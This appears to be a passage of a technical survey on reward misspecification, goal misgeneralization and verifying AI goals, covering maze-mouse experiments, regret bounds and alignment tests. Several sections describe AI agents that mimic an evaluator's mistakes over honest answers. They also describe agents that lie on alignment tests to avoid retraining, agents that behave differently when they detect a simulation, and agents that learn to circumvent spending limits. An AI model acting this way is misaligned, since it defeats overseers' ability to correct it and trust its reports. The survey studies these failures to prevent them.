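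Whether this happens depends on how large the rare errors get. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the KL penalty works if the errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models measured in the paper were consistent with light tails, but the paper warns that future sources of reward may be different.

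A penalty that rises faster supports a bound on true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy, and ρ is the correlation between the two rewards under the same policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of (new probability / reference probability) − 1 over answers drawn from the new policy. If the new policy always gives an answer that has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference policy, √χ² is about 1,000 and the KL divergence is 13.8.

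If ρ is 0.9, the proxy reward rises by 0.8 standard deviations and χ² is 1, the true reward rises by at least 0.4 standard deviations. If the policy must move further for the same proxy gain and χ² is 4, the bound falls slightly below zero and no longer guarantees an improvement. So an accuracy test on the old policy's answers supports a guarantee about the new policy only while the two policies remain close.

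In an RLHF experiment, Laidlaw and colleagues used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Training without a penalty cut the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16. The best KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty to 16.94. The usual KL penalty therefore did nearly as well as the chi-squared penalty, which is the one the theorem covers.

That comparison involved single answers. For an agent that acts over many steps, the bound requires χ² to compare how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. Limiting the change in each action isn't enough, because small changes can accumulate. In a simulation of diabetes care, repeated insulin doses that were slightly smaller pushed blood sugar far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can support a general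 bound of this kind, which is a serious limitation now that language models carry out long tasks.

Staying close also costs something when good answers are rare. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study methods that sample answers from a reference policy and use a reward model to choose among them. For any such method, there is a case in which the regret is at least

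¼ × √(coverage × mean squared error of the reward model).

Coverage measures how rare the better policy's answers are under the reference policy. It is 10,000 if the better policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in 10,000 tries. With a typical error of 0.01, regret can then be at least 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, whichever method the developers use.

One popular method samples n answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The reward model scores this answer higher than a newly sampled one n/(n + 1) of the time, or 99% for n = 99. But according to *Privacy Without Regret* (2026), the method's worst-case regret grows roughly with the square root of n.

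### When to stop training

Goodhart's law is the informal principle that a measure becomes less useful once people make it a target. In training, it predicts that optimizing a proxy reward will first raise the true reward and then lower it. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) reports such a drop in 19.3% of its experiments in small simulated environments, and derives a rule for stopping training before the drop.

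The rule treats a policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A reward is then a direction, and a policy's total reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction. Let θ be an upper limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward, ignoring differences that can't affect how the rewards rank policies. A training step at an angle φ to the proxy reward is certain to raise the true reward only if φ + θ is below 90°. Since the proxy gain is proportional to cos φ, developers should stop once

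proxy gain / length of the step < sin θ × size of the proxy reward.

If θ is 30°, training stops when a step gains less than half the proxy reward that a step of the same length would gain by going straight in the proxy's direction. As long as the proxy reward gained per unit of length keeps falling during training, stopping there gives the policy with the highest guaranteed true reward of all those training passes through.

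For training that always takes the steepest available path, there is also a bound on regret. If both rewards have size 1 and the angle between them is exactly θ,

regret ≤ diameter − distance from the starting policy × cos θ,

where the diameter is the greatest distance between any two policies. If training has covered 80% of the diameter and θ is 30°, the regret is at most 31% of the diameter. Stopping early can leave a good deal of that regret in place. In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

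It is better to measure the angle than average error on old data. The angle belongs to a family of distances, and *STARC* (2023) proves that these distances bound worst-case regret from both above and below. But if the true angle is larger than θ, the guarantee no longer holds and the outcome can be as bad as with no stopping rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle with an expensive source of true rewards, such as expert judgement, but experts can be wrong too.

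### When the evaluator makes mistakes

Fluri and colleagues treat people's choices as noisy evidence of the true reward. Friedl and colleagues consider what happens when people get answers wrong in ways an agent can predict.

In an example from Friedl and colleagues, an agent labels pieces of code correct or incorrect, and a human engineer checks the labels. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its label matches the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. The developers want the agent to be honest, meaning that it gives its own best guess about the code. The proxy goal is to give the label the engineer would give. Friedl and colleagues call an agent that does this an evaluation simulator.

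The engineer's mistakes are learnable if, given everything the agent observes, the engineer's most likely verdict on some training question differs from the answer most likely to be true. Every robustly capable agent is then an evaluation simulator (Theorem 5.1). An agent that is optimal throughout training must give the most likely verdict, because only that verdict earns the maximum expected reward. An earlier theorem about capable agents implies that such an agent also has an accurate model of its environment, so the verdict it gives on that question is not its own best guess at the truth.

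An agent can learn to reproduce an evaluator's mistakes only if it can predict when they are likely. Suppose the engineer misses 40% of timing bugs. If the agent can tell only that a piece of code has such a bug, its best answer is still "incorrect", which matches the verdict 60% of the time. But if the misses are concentrated in long files, where the engineer overlooks nearly every timing bug, an agent that also observes file length earns more reward by labelling buggy code in long files "correct". Mistakes that look random to a weaker agent can therefore give a more perceptive one a reason to answer falsely, even though the engineer's verdicts are the same.

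Developers might respond by training only on code that the engineer judges without error. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator then both get perfect scores. They differ later, on adversarial code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. By Theorem 5.2, if the evaluator makes mistakes in some situation but none in training, a training method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof applies Lemma 1, with honesty and agreement with the engineer as the two goals.

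Removing the mistakes from the feedback therefore makes failure possible rather than certain. The objective would no longer be wrong, but the system could still learn the wrong goal.

Liu and colleagues describe training in which another language model, rather than a person, compares the answers, and training on mathematics and code in which software checks them. Automatic checks avoid the noise in human preferences, but software tests can also miss errors. For example, if the tests never include an empty file, code that crashes on empty files passes, and an agent that predicts the test results has no reason to call that code incorrect.

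Theorem 5.1 covers only agents that are exactly optimal in training, but an honest agent that loses one label in 10,000 to learnable mistakes may be close enough to optimal for real training. The theorem also assumes that the agent's answer doesn't influence what it reports on, which fits a code checker better than an agent that edits the code. Theorem 5.2 has the same limits as Lemma 1. Telling the truth may be easier to learn than an engineer's blind spots, and evidence from inside the network may help developers select for truthfulness.

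Mistaken evaluators weaken the bounds on reward error too. Developers usually measure a reward model's error against people's verdicts, so a model that copies all of the engineer's verdicts, including the mistaken ones, has a measured error of zero. To find its real error, they need a better check on some of the hard cases, such as running the code for a week or paying several specialists to examine it. They can then add those cases to the training data with correct labels, but the guarantee still doesn't cover code that the specialists also misjudge.

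## Training methods with a guarantee on goal generalization

Even if every reward is correct, training can produce a mouse that runs to the corner, because doing so lowers its reward in only a few mazes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a different training objective rules this out. It targets the mouse's result in whichever maze it handles worst, instead of its average result. The guarantee covers every proxy goal, including ones nobody has thought of, but it holds only if training achieves the objective, which it sometimes failed to do in their experiments.

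### Average reward and worst-case regret

The theorems are about levels, which are complete settings of an environment, such as a maze with its walls, the mouse's starting square and the position of the cheese. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. It is C-distinguishing if some policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best result under the intended goal. The constant C sets a threshold that an earlier definition lacked. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues never formally specified how little reward an agent must earn for its behavior to count as goal misgeneralization.

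In a proxy-distinguishing shift, a share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the deployment levels are C-distinguishing, and the rest are non-distinguishing.

Standard reinforcement learning maximizes expected value, the average total reward over the training levels. Real training stops slightly short of the maximum, so Theorem 1 considers every policy within a tolerance ε of it. The theorem assumes rewards are scaled so that their total lies between 0 and 1. If α ≤ ε, at least one policy within the tolerance is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and loses more than β × C there under the intended goal.

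Suppose 1% of training mazes are distinguishing and training stops within 0.02 of the best average. The corner-seeking mouse loses nothing in the other 99% of training mazes and at most 1 in each distinguishing maze, so its average loss in training is at most 0.01, which is within the tolerance. Suppose also that in use every maze is distinguishing, with the cheese ten steps from the mouse. The cheese is then worth about 0.904 with the discount used earlier, and the mouse loses that amount in every maze.

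Theorem 1, like the lemma that Friedl and colleagues prove about ambiguous training, shows what training may produce but not how likely that outcome is. Unlike the lemma, it doesn't require the two goals to agree perfectly in training, so it describes real training better.

The alternative objective is minimax expected regret. An imaginary adversary picks the levels where a policy's regret is highest, and the aim of training is to minimize this maximum regret. According to Theorem 2, any policy within ε of the best on this objective loses at most ε on average in use, whatever the mix of levels. With the same tolerance as before, the mouse loses at most 0.02 instead of 0.904.

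### Why the proof works

The proof takes three steps:

1. A mouse that can see the whole maze can take the best route in each one. Some policy therefore has zero regret in every maze, and the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero.
2. A policy within 0.02 of that minimum has a regret of at most 0.02 in its worst maze.
3. Its regret in every other maze is no higher, so its average regret over any mix of mazes is also at most 0.02.

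The proxy goal appears in none of these steps, and neither does α or β.

The second tolerance of 0.02 is harder to achieve than the first, however, because it applies to the worst case rather than an average. If expected-value training came within 0.0001 of the best average, the mouse's average loss in the distinguishing 1% of training mazes would be at most 0.0001/0.01, or 0.01. Expected-value training can therefore work too, but it has to be more precise when the distinguishing mazes are rarer. If they were one in a million, the same bound of 0.01 would require a tolerance of one hundred-millionth.

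Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse of Theorem 2, that a policy that loses at most ε on every possible mix of levels must be within ε of the best on minimax regret. The condition and the conclusion are therefore equivalent. The condition is the right one to train for, but all of the difficulty lies in meeting it and in verifying that training has met it. For example, developers have to find a mouse's worst maze to check that its regret there is at most 0.02.

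The bound is still useful if the adversary is slightly imperfect. If the adversary always finds levels within η of the highest regret, the bound becomes ε + η. With ε at 0.02 and η at 0.05, the mouse loses at most 0.07. But if the adversary never finds the mazes with the cheese outside the corner, η is about 0.9 and the bound is useless.

The adversary also has to maximize regret rather than minimize reward. An unsolvable maze has the lowest possible reward, but its regret is zero because no policy could have done better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary minimize reward, it filled its collection with mazes in which walls blocked the way to the cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of its mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of mazes from the ordinary generator with the cheese in the corner. The mice never learned to do well in any kind of maze.

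### Three tasks in a maze

The experiments used mazes on a 13-by-13 grid and three tasks.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys as well as opening chests | About 10% |

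Ordinary training here means domain randomization, which draws fresh mazes from a fixed mix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing mazes in that mix from one in 100,000 to one in ten, and also tried mixes with no distinguishing mazes and with only distinguishing mazes. At shares below those in the table, the mice did badly in distinguishing mazes. They still did well in the other mazes and scored highly by the proxy goal, so they had not lost their ability.

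Two regret-based methods drew mazes from the same mix. Robust prioritized level replay estimates the mouse's regret in each maze it draws, keeps the mazes with the highest estimates, and trains the mouse only on those. ACCEL does the same and also makes small random changes to the stored mazes, keeping the variants with high regret. In the main experiments, these changes could add a wall or move the mouse's starting square, but they could not turn a non-distinguishing maze into a distinguishing one.

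In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods produced mice that sought the cheese when 1% of mazes were distinguishing, while domain randomization needed 10%. The strongest combination, ACCEL with an exact calculation of regret, worked in all three tasks at every share above zero, down to one maze in 100,000. Other combinations failed below some threshold, because an adversary can keep a rare maze only after drawing it. When ACCEL could move the cheese, it prevented the failure even if the original mix contained no distinguishing mazes.

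These gains require more computing time. In the two cheese tasks, a run took about 80 minutes with the regret-based methods and 40 with domain randomization, because the adversary needs extra attempts at each maze to estimate regret. Using the extra time to train longer with domain randomization helped less. In Cheese on a Dish with one distinguishing maze in 1,000, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the wrong goal after 200 million steps. When distinguishing mazes were rarer, even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

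Another experiment shows how much ordinary training relies on inductive bias. The mouse's input normally included six copies of the map showing the dish and one copy of the map showing the cheese, which made the dish easier to learn. With only one copy of the dish map, all methods were fairly robust even when distinguishing mazes were rare. Extra copies made domain randomization much more likely to fail but made little difference to the regret-based methods. This is good evidence that the adversary is working as it should under the theorem, because the guarantee isn't supposed to depend on which goal is easier to learn.

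However, none of the trained mice is known to meet the bound. The researchers tested mice in 122 copies of one maze that differed only in the cheese's position. A mouse that met the bound would have no blind spots, meaning cheese positions where it reliably does worse, but some mice trained with regret-based methods had them.

### Regret that nobody can measure

Calculating regret exactly requires knowing the best possible result in each maze. This is easy when a mouse only has to find cheese, because an algorithm can compute the shortest path. In Keys and Chests, it required checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for every maze. No such calculation exists for most tasks that people care about.

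The practical alternative takes the highest reward the agent has ever earned in a level and subtracts its current average reward there. When ACCEL used this method in Keys and Chests, it did worse than domain randomization, and the adversary no longer favoured distinguishing mazes.

The reason is that this estimate compares the agent only with its own past. Suppose a mouse has always picked up all ten keys in a maze before opening any of its three chests. It has never done better than it does now, so its estimated regret is close to zero, although a mouse that went to the chests sooner would get much more reward. In training mazes with ten chests, a mouse often opens some quickly by luck, which shows that a better result is possible, but this happens less often with only three chests. The adversary therefore fails to select the mazes that would correct the mouse's behavior. ACCEL suffered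 more than the simpler method, apparently because it could alter mazes more freely and so followed the bad estimates further.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, say that current approximations of regret fail to identify challenging levels, especially as environments grow. Their own measure, maximised negative advantage, did better in experiments, particularly in large environments. A better measure makes an adversary more likely to find the right levels, but the theorem needs a limit on how far the adversary's choices can be from the worst case.

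An older approach, PAIRED, trains a second agent and uses the difference between the two agents' rewards to estimate regret. This helps if the second agent finds better solutions, but if both agents have learned to seek the corner, the difference is zero in every maze.

### A language model in place of the mouse

For a language model that does computer tasks, a level might be a simulated office with files, colleagues, websites and an instruction. Each assumption behind Theorem 2 is much harder to satisfy in this setting.

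The reward must be correct in the distinguishing levels. If errors in the reward never change a policy's total reward by more than δ in any level, the bound on true regret rises from ε to ε + 2δ, because the errors can make the best policy look worse and the trained one look better. With ε at 0.02 and δ at 0.05, true regret could be as high as 0.12. But a learned reward can be badly wrong in rare cases, and an adversary that searches for high regret will tend to find them. Suppose the reward for an office task depends only on whether the agent finished it, and the agent stops when it encounters a spending limit. The agent then has high regret under this reward in every level with such a limit. The adversary would supply more of these levels, and the agent would learn to get around spending limits.

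The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes two ways developers already score agents on tasks generated by software. One system attaches a program to each task to check the result. Another, ZeroGUI, uses a vision-language model to estimate the reward from screenshots of what the agent did. A program can check whether a file is in the right folder, but neither method is certain to detect that the agent ignored an instruction along the way.

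The levels must also include everything the agent will meet in use. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that developers can train in a very wide range of situations, perhaps with a simulator or a learned model of the world. That is plausible for mazes but less so for a general assistant, because a simulated office can contain thousands of tasks and still lack an important feature of a real one. An agent that can tell a simulation from a real office could also pursue the intended goal only in the simulation. It would have zero regret in every level available to the adversary, so the theorem does not rule this out.

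Goals can generalize beyond the cases the guarantee covers. In one experiment, the distinguishing training mazes had cheese only in a small region around the corner, while the test mazes had it anywhere. The regret-based methods still produced cheese-seeking mice in some cases, while domain randomization did poorly for every region size. This is encouraging, but a developer who counts on it is relying on inductive bias rather than on the guarantee.

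The assumption that the adversary can find the rare levels may become easier to meet as models improve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable systems should be more capable adversaries, so the method should improve as the problem gets more serious. Language models can already act as adversaries. In *COvolve* (2026), they generate both the environments and the policies in a zero-sum game.

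But an adversary for a language model has many more proxies to expose than one for a newly trained mouse, because the model brings associations from its earlier training. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested such an agent in grid worlds. The agent succeeded every time it needed a key to open a door, but keys that served no purpose also affected its behaviour. The paper conjectures that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The theorem covers such proxies in principle, but only if the adversary includes useless keys in the test environments.

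The proof's first step also fails if the agent can't see everything relevant to its task. Suppose a mouse reaches a one-way fork without knowing which branch leads to cheese worth 0.82. Choosing at random gives it an expected regret of 0.41, whichever branch has the cheese. If no other maze forces a higher regret, 0.41 is the lowest achievable worst-case regret, and the training objective provides no incentive to reduce regret below that in other mazes. With a tolerance of 0.02, the mouse could lose up to 0.43 even in mazes where it sees everything. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement that would keep improving performance on the other levels after regret on the worst ones reaches its minimum. An AI assistant constantly faces similar uncertainty because users leave much of what they want unsaid.

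Finally, the guarantee covers one particular policy, but developers of leading models train them in several stages. If a later stage teaches the model to write shorter answers, for example, its weights change and a bound established earlier no longer applies. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined agents from more than 100 training sequences, each in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. The paper notes that researchers know comparatively little about how such sequences shape behaviour outside training.

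### Asking for help

If no available level distinguishes the two mice's goals, both mice have zero regret on every available level, so minimax regret can't separate them. For that case, Abdel Sadek and colleagues point to a different approach, in which the agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations. The mouse could then keep its wrong goal, as long as it stopped to ask for help when it saw cheese outside the corner.

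Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let an agent ask for help in CoinRun. They trained this agent in levels with the coin at the far right. They trained a second agent, which stood in for a human expert, in levels with the coin in random places. When the first agent asked for help in a random-coin level, the second agent chose the first agent's next move.

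The simplest methods had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which move to make. Agents using any of the five versions of this method got the coin more often than an agent that never asked, even when requests were rare. But they usually asked after reaching the right-hand wall, and seldom when they came upon a coin in the middle of a level. An agent heading for the wall has no doubt about its next move until it gets there, so its uncertainty is a poor signal that its goal is wrong.

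Trinh and colleagues then used a program that detects unusual inputs. It was barely better than the measures of uncertainty when applied to the screen images, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal representation of the images, but only about as well as asking the expert for help at random moments. Random requests, which had also clearly beaten the uncertainty-based methods, probably worked because some came early in the level, while the expert could still steer the agent to the coin.

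To see how much better the timing could be, the researchers trained two further systems on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. Both did far better than every other method. The one that took the screen as input called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that took only the first agent's internal representation as input called the expert 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It had learned to call near ledges, where the coins often were. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's representation seems to leave out the coin, which in training gave the agent no information it couldn't get from the wall.

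### A bound for agents that ask

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves a theorem about an agent that faces T situations in a row and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. A catastrophe is a mistake that nobody can undo. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T situations minus the agent's chance of doing so.

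The first result is negative. If the agent asks the mentor in a shrinking share of situations as T grows, then in some cases the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe even though the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so advice about one section doesn't help in another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million situations and 1,000 questions. The agent asks nothing about at least nine-tenths of the sections, so it can only guess there. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only one in 40,000 in this construction, but after hundreds of thousands of wrong guesses the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

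The positive result requires two more assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn. Advice must also carry over between similar situations, a condition Plaut and colleagues call local generalization. If the agent uses the mentor's advice for one situation in another, the chance of avoiding catastrophe may change by at most a constant L times the distance between the two. The agent then proceeds as follows:

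1. A learning algorithm proposes an action, based on what the mentor has done so far.
2. If the mentor chose that same action in a nearby situation, the agent takes it.
3. Otherwise, the agent asks and does what the mentor would do.

The agent also occasionally asks at random, so the algorithm keeps learning. The learning algorithm limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second step limits how bad each one can be. As T grows, both the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks go to zero.

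*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must earn reward as well as avoid disaster, in environments where some mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. Both the number of questions the agent asks and the amount by which its total reward falls short of the mentor's grow more slowly than T.

These bounds are attractive for alignment mainly because the agent never sees a reward. The same behaviour satisfies the bound for every reward that meets the assumptions, including one that the operators have in mind but couldn't write down. The operators need a mentor who acts on the intended goal, which is often easier to provide than a correct reward function. The procedure also fixes the rule for asking, so a learned policy with a proxy goal can't override it. However, the guarantee depends on how good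 the mentor is, and it applies only to agents that follow this procedure. It doesn't cover a language model that has been instructed to ask when in doubt.

The number of questions is a serious obstacle. It grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)),

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, an agent facing a million situations would ask in about 3% of them if n is 1. If n is 100, it would ask in about 93%, and the share would fall to 10% only after 10^202 situations. Plaut and colleagues expect that starting the agent with existing data could improve this a lot, since it would no longer have to learn everything by asking.

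The agent must also correctly measure how far each situation is from those it has asked about. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build. In CoinRun, if the agent measured distance with its own internal representation, a level with the coin in the middle could look almost the same as one with the coin at the wall, and the agent would run past the coin without asking.

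## Certifying a trained system's goal from its behaviour

A buyer or outside inspector usually receives a system after training, too late to choose minimax-regret training or set a rule for asking a mentor. They can still question the system, set it tasks and watch what it does. Whether this can certify the system's goal depends mostly on what they can justifiably assume about the system. Two questions can be enough if the assumptions are strong, but no amount of observation can rule out even one action if they are weak.

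### A driving test for agents

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a "driver's test" for agents, a short set of questions that an agent passes only if it is aligned with a human's values. They represent those values by a reward function R. An agent is ε-aligned in an environment if its regret, the amount by which its policy falls short of the best result under R, is at most ε from every starting state. Exact alignment means that ε is zero.

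This definition is about results, so the corner-seeking mouse is exactly aligned in a maze with the cheese in the corner.

The test depends on two assumptions. The agent must be rational, which means that it always chooses an action with the highest expected total of some reward R′ of its own. And both rewards must be weighted sums of the same known features of a state:

R(s) = w₁ × feature₁(s) + … + w_k × feature_k(s).

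The agent may give the features different weights. It is aligned if every policy that is best for R′ is also best for R. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a maze non-distinguishing when it meets this condition. The tester therefore only needs to know that the agent's weights lie in the region where the condition holds, not their exact values.

Suppose the mouse is in a corridor 50 steps long, with the cheese at one end and the corner at the other, and a run ends when the mouse reaches either. The human gives the cheese a weight of 1 and the corner a weight of 0, so the right move is always towards the cheese. The mouse gives them weights c and k, and a reward shrinks by 1% with every step. One step from the corner, the mouse can get 0.99k by going to the corner or about 0.61c by going to the cheese, so it makes the right move only if k is below about 0.62c. In the middle of the corridor, it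 makes the right move if k is below c. A mouse with c = 1 and k = 0.9 would pass a test in the middle and fail one next to the corner.

The question about the square next to the corner is the most demanding, so if the mouse answers it correctly, the tester doesn't need to ask about the other squares. The tester then only needs to ask whether the mouse would rather reach the cheese than reach nothing, which establishes whether c is positive. A rational mouse that answers both questions correctly is aligned on every square of the corridor.

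The general method works the same way. Each pair of a right and a wrong action in some state gives an inequality that the agent's weights must satisfy. The tester computes all of these inequalities, deletes those that follow from the others, and asks the agent about the rest. In Brown and colleagues' example of a small island world, two questions remain. One tests whether the agent would rather reach its destination than keep walking, and the other whether it would rather walk on land than enter the water.

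Because the inequalities are strict, an agent passes this test only if it prefers the right action to the wrong one. An agent that values every outcome equally therefore fails, which closes the loophole in Friedl and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization.

Testers can ask about the reward, the total reward the agent expects, or which of two routes it prefers. With ten features, they need at most ten questions if they ask about the reward in particular states. They need more if they ask about expected totals, but at most 50 if each action can lead to no more than four next states.

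Brown and colleagues also prove that two questions can cover infinitely many environments if the tester can build any environment and see the agent's complete policy there. An agent that passes is ε-aligned in every environment with the same states and the same reward, even if the available moves and their effects differ. The proof uses the fact that if two rewards R and R′ differ by at most ε(1 − γ)/2 in every state, where γ is the discount factor, then any policy's total reward differs by at most ε/2 between them. An agent optimal for R′ can therefore lose at most ε under R. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a permitted loss of 0.1, the two rewards must match to within 0.0005 in every state.

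### What the answers are worth

If the test is used to check whether a system learned a proxy, its weakest part is the list of features. In the corridor, the tester knew that the corner might matter to the mouse and included it. If the mouse was really drawn to yellow things and the list left out colour, the test would have no questions about colour, and the mouse could pass and later run after a yellow object. Brown and colleagues call the shared linear features their biggest assumption. They reply that the features can be as complex as a neural network can make them, and that robots can increasingly detect when their features don't explain what a person wants and ask for new ones. That helps when the robot lacks a feature the human cares about, but a system with a proxy goal is usually responding to a feature that its operators never thought of.

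Most of the questions also require the agent to report something about itself, and the proof treats each report as a fact about R′. The theorem therefore holds only if the reports are true, but truthfulness isn't among its stated conditions. The assumption of rationality makes this worse, because an agent that chooses its actions to maximize R′ has reason to choose its answers the same way. If the corner-seeking mouse could talk, and knew that its owners would retrain it for failing and let it into the maze for passing, it would get more of what it wants by answering like a cheese-seeking mouse.

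Watching an agent's actions avoids the problem of false reports, at least while the agent has no reason to act differently when watched. But Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of observed actions can establish exact alignment, even in an environment with finitely many states and actions. A mouse that chooses directions at random might choose well every time the tester looks. With two directions to choose from, it gets 20 observations right about once in a million tries, so the theorem rules out only certainty, and the 3/n rule still gives 95% confidence. The number of places to watch is a bigger problem. If the mouse need not be rational, its behaviour on one square is no evidence about its behaviour on the next, so the tester has to observe it on every square.

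For agents that reveal only their actions, Brown and colleagues tried three ways of picking a few informative squares to test in random grid worlds. The best, adapted from a method for teaching by example, was nearly always right. They also tested agents in a driving simulator where the tester's reward was hidden and had to be inferred from preferences between routes. With simulated preferences, the best tests classified every agent correctly, one of them with only six questions. In a small pilot with real people's preferences, a test was right 72% of the time. The pilot is the case closest to real use, where nobody has written down the intended goal.

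### Predicting an agent with a known goal

Brown and colleagues ask about the agent's reward and assume that the agent understands its world. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) instead assume that the verifier knows what the agent is trying to maximize, and ask how well its past behaviour predicts its choices in a new situation.

The assumption is that the agent behaves as if it had a world model, a set of beliefs about what causes what, and chooses the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. The verifier can't see the model. But if the agent is grounded in an environment, its beliefs about the results of each decision there match the real probabilities. Grounding is plausible for an agent with enough practice in that environment.

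An agent is weakly predictable in a new situation if the verifier can rule out at least one decision. To rule one out, the verifier looks at the preference gap between two decisions, which is how much more utility the agent expects from one than the other. With utility between 0 and 1, the gap runs from −1 to 1. If the gap in favour of decision A over B is above zero in every world model that fits the observations, the agent won't choose B.

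Bellot and colleagues illustrate this with a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Their example can be reduced to five hidden types of patient, each making up 20% of the population. Every patient belongs to group 0 or group 1, depending on blood pressure.

| Patient type | Blood pressure group | Recovers with treatment 0 | Recovers with treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | No | Yes |
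| 2 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | 0 | No | No |

Treatment 1 works for 60% of these patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so an AI whose goal is patient recovery prescribes treatment 1. The hospital is now considering using the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which puts them all in group 1. Which treatment will it choose?

Patients of types 1 and 4 were already in group 1. Among them, treatment 1 cures one type that treatment 0 doesn't, which gives it a lead of 0.2 as a share of the whole population. The other three types, 60% of patients, were always in group 0, so we can't tell from the AI's record what it believes would happen to them in group 1. It may believe that treatment 1 would cure all of them and treatment 0 none, or the reverse. The gap in favour of treatment 1 can therefore be anything from 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 to 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, which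 means the gap in favour of treatment 0 can be as low as −0.8.

Both of the smallest possible gaps, −0.4 and −0.8, are negative, so the verifier can't rule out either treatment. Better statistics wouldn't help, because different world models can reproduce every frequency in the AI's record. Bellot and colleagues give two. In one, treatment 1 would cure 80% of patients taking the second drug and treatment 0 would cure 20%. In the other, treatment 1 would cure 40% and treatment 0 would cure 80%.

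If the agent has no other information about a case, and its decision doesn't affect the condition z that is about to change, the bound is

smallest gap in favour of A over B = P(z and success with A) − P(z and success with B) − (1 − P(z)).

P(z) is the share of past cases in which the condition already held. The verifier can rule out B only if A's lead in those cases is larger than the share of cases about to change. If 90% of patients had been in group 1 from the start and treatment 1 still had a lead of 0.2, the smallest gap would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1, and the verifier could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose treatment 0.

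If a verifier has watched a mouse only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, P(z) is zero for every other position of the cheese, and the bound is −1. This holds even if the verifier is certain that the mouse wants cheese, because the mouse may have mistaken beliefs about how to reach it when it is elsewhere. Certifying that a system has the right goal would therefore not be enough to predict what it does in an unfamiliar situation.

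### When the agent may be pursuing a proxy

Bellot and colleagues then drop the assumption that the agent wants what the verifier measures. The medical AI may have formed its own idea of recovery, which agrees only partly with the hospital's. Suppose that whenever a patient recovers by the hospital's measure, the AI's measure also counts a recovery with a probability of at least 0.9. The smallest gaps are then at least

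0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64 in favour of treatment 1, and
0.9 × 0.2 − 1 = −0.82 in favour of treatment 0,

where 0.4 and 0.2 are the shares of all patients who were in group 1 and recovered with each treatment. If nothing connects the two measures, both bounds are −1, the lowest value a gap can have, and the AI's record contains no information about its choice.

The condition behind these bounds is weaker than it sounds, although the bounds are only a little worse than −0.4 and −0.8. It covers only the patients who recover, so an AI that counts every patient as a success satisfies it. That AI is indifferent between the treatments, and since the verifier can't exclude it, no record could rule out a decision. The formula gives the same result, because a probability minus 1 is never above zero. Suppose the AI's measure must also count at least 90% of the hospital's failures as failures. The bound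 is then −0.46 in favour of treatment 1, close to the −0.4 for an AI with exactly the right goal. A proxy that agrees with the intended goal on both successes and failures therefore weakens the bound only slightly here, as long as somebody can establish the agreement.

The hard part is establishing that the outcomes the operators measure agree with a quantity inside the agent that nobody can measure from outside. Good results in training don't establish this, since the corner-seeking mouse also had good results in training.

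The other assumptions can be loosened too, at a price. The table collects the smallest gaps in the medical example.

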